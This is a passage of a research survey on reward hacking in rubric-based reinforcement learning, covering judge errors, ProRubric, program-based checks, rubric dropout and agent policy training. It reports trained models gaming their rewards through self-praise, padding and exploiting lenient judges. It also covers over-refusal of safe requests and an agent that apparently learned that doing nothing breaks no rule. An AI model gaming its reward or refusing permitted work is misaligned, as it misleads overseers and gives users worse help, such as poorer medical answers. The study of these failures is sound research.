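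Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced errors into the reward by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On instruction-following tasks, this began after about 116 training steps for particular words and 478 for self-praise. Exploitation began sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training was already making it more common.

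Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The planted bonus was large and reliable, so a model would probably take longer to find a real judge's weaker biases.

### How far the training score drifts

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured naturally occurring errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At Scale AI, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions using either GPT-4o mini, a weak judge, or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

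Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as false only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | False share of new credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
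| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Jitter could explain part of the rise. A judge sometimes credits a criterion by accident, and as the model runs out of real improvements, these accidents make up a larger share of the new credits. But the model trained with GPT-4o mini also got worse on HealthBench. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

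The false credits fall into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the exact one. GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both. Clauses that join several requirements with "and" are therefore a risk with either judge.

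In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the independent judge. On difficult HealthBench questions, the score GPT-4o mini gave an 8-billion-parameter model climbed to 72%. The score Claude gave it peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, and the gap between the judges grew from 29 points to 44. On science questions, Claude's score for the model fell about 22 points from its peak.

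A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud's panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Judges without a rubric are also an uncertain standard. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared trained and untrained models using two such judges. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. Both preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue and the untrained one in medicine, so the evidence of harm is firmest in medicine.

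All these comparisons use models as the independent judges. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) added a human check when they trained models to avoid harmful answers. The reward came from Jev, the probability classifier in the earlier comparison of rubric judges. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one.

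Training made the models much safer overall. With an added reward for helpfulness, the success rate of harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. According to a separate safety classifier, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed also became rarer in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. They usually declined more slowly than the harmful answers Jev could detect, so they made up a growing share of the harmful answers that remained.

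When Lee's team rounded Jev's probability to a pass-or-fail reward, confidently missed harm increased in both runs. This is probably because an answer with a 49% chance of being harmful then earns the same reward as one with a 1% chance, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to make a passing answer safer.

Two people labelled 200 answers from late in training and found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. Other judges, including leading models, caught at most one of the ten. The sample is small and chosen from Jev's own mistakes, but it suggests that stronger judges don't catch everything Jev misses. Mukherjee's judges of Indian-language answers also shared a standard that differed from people's.

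### Penalties and criteria that must hold together

Most rubrics reward a model for adding things. In the rubrics that Mahmoud's team analysed, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

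Mahmoud and colleagues did not test adding more criteria that deduct points, which seems the natural remedy. In Gunjal's medical experiment, removing the pitfall criteria did not change the HealthBench score. Deductions are also weak in a weighted sum, because a model can earn the points back on other criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures how edits to an untrained model's medical answers change the reward. Naming a specific item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

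The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on the kind of criteria used in training and on separate physician-written criteria.

| Model | Question-specific criteria | Separate physician criteria |
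|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained with a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In response to the message "My baby has a fever", the weighted-sum model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, while the ProRubric model wrote 5,300 and met both. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since shortening the weighted-sum model's answers by 42% didn't change its physician score.

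ProRubric recovered less than half of the loss. A model trained to imitate example answers scored higher than the untrained model on the physician criteria and about as well as ProRubric on the others, so a developer with good sample answers should try imitation first. Grouping also means a judge has to check several requirements at once, and Mahmoud's judges made their most common mistake when doing that.

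### Checks that a program can make

Confident wording in a reply doesn't affect a program's grading. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used programs to grade replies wherever possible in Huawei's training on questions about images. For a criterion with a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model copies the value from the reply and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't fill in an answer that the reply omitted.

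The researchers tested this reward on replies written to deserve no credit. Without the program, the judge wrongly credited 15.1% of criteria for replies with no final answer and 21.2% for replies designed to fool it. With the program, the rates were 11.5% and 18.0%. Accuracy on ordinary replies was about 95% with or without the program, so an ordinary evaluation would not have shown the benefit.

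The full method beat a reward based only on the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 tests. The method includes several changes, so this comparison doesn't show how much the program contributed.

Some policies can be written almost entirely as programs. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) compiled short security policies for AI agents into checks on each action. For example, a rule might block a bank transfer unless the user named the recipient. The agents worked on tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions in the material they read. Training then taught a small Qwen model to prefer its own successful, compliant attempts over those that broke a rule.

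The share of attempts with a violation on new tasks fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. It fell only to 31.9% when the rejected attempts had failed without breaking a rule, so most of the gain came from the policy checks.

A model can still satisfy a program without being helpful. On travel tasks that required an action, such as making a booking, the agent's success rate fell from 64.3% to zero. The agent may have learned that doing nothing breaks no rule, but the sample is tiny, as the figures are consistent with 9 successes in 14 attempts. The program can also misstate the policy. Of 71 successful attempts it rejected, 26 contained an action the user had requested.

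A judge model can provide a better training reward than a fixed check. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained models to operate a computer, using rewards from either a program or a judge model. The program's rewards led to the highest success rate on training tasks, but the judge's rewards led to a success rate 3.3 points higher on test tasks, with a standard error of 1.15.

### Changing the rubric during training

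Because a fixed rubric can't anticipate every way a model might exploit it, Rezaei's team revised theirs throughout training. Before each update, a model compared answers from the model being trained with answers from an earlier version of it, then wrote criteria for differences that the rubric didn't cover. The team again trained Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Fixed human-written rubric | Revised rubric |
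|---|---|---|
| General questions, human-written criteria | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Expert questions, human-written criteria | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 30.4 |

The revised rubric did best on every test, and a judge not used in training scored the human-written criteria. But adjusting for length removes most of the AlpacaEval gain, so the revisions did not stop the model from benefiting from longer answers. Rezaei and colleagues also did not track the gap between the training judge and an independent one.

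In the bank's case, a comparison would reveal the new stock sentence. But the model writing the criteria would have no human verdict on that sentence, so it could as easily reward it as forbid it. *Open Rubric System* (2026) takes a different approach that suits this case, adapting the criteria to each pair of answers and letting the judge call the pair "the same", so a trivial difference need not affect the reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts.

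A simpler method is to ignore a random part of the rubric at every step, so that no single trick is rewarded every time. When Yang's team dropped about half the criteria, Claude's average score late in training rose from 28.2 to 30.1 on the medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on the science questions. In-domain training scores hardly changed.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score fell 16 points from its peak instead of 22. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have kept the score at 67.5, well above the average late in the run with dropout. Finding the peak requires regular checks by a stronger judge, which cost Yang and colleagues about 20 times as much per word as the training judge.

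Mahmoud's team found a cheaper signal than the panel's score. They had the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. When the model was trained with the weak judge, this likelihood stopped rising midway through training. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

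### Adding graded examples or a trained reward model

OpenAI's rule-based reward already combined rules with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Mu and colleagues also added the rules to two reward models that had made the assistant too cautious. Refusals of safe requests fell by 16% with the model trained on human safety ratings and by 10% with the one trained on outdated safety data. When they used the rules alone for safety requests, refusals of safe ones rose slightly. The combination therefore reduced excessive caution, but they did not measure whether it made the reward harder to exploit.

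Training the judge on graded examples improves its accuracy. After Huawei trained its judge on about 18,000 replies graded by leading models, the share of criteria it assessed correctly rose from 71.7% to 95.0%. But the trained judge still gave undeserved credit on 18.0% of criteria when replies were designed to fool it.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples also miss some of the same harmful answers as Jev. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had missed, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. WildGuard, another safety classifier, missed 16. When Lee and colleagues used WildGuard as the reward, missed harm increased in one of two runs, according to one of the two models used to check the results.

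None of these experiments trains a model twice with the same policy, once with human-graded examples in the judge's prompt and once without. It is therefore unknown whether examples that improve a judge's agreement with people also make the judge harder to exploit.

### Rules outside the rubric

The best evidence that trained compliance carries over to new rules comes from Yu's agents. When Yu left one group of tasks and its rules out of training, the share of attempts with a violation on those tasks still fell by about half, from 34.8% to 16.7%. The rate for a model trained on that group was within 2.6 points of this. But every set of rules used the same few kinds of check, such as whether the user had named a recipient, so the new rules closely resembled the old ones.

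OpenAI also reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios. An unfamiliar scenario can still fall under a familiar rule, as when a user encodes a request for help with a crime, so handling new scenarios isn't the same as following a new rule.

In medicine, the rubric-trained model did much worse on the physician criteria left out of its training, even though they covered the same kind of conversation. Improving compliance with some rules can evidently reduce compliance with others.

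These experiments don't test what happens when a rule is reversed after training. If the bank decided to allow recommendations of its own savings accounts, an assistant trained under the old policy might keep refusing even with the new policy in its prompt. Llama Guard's poor results with Bluesky's policy make that plausible. The bank could check by keeping a few clauses out of training, reversing one it had included, and having its compliance team judge the replies.
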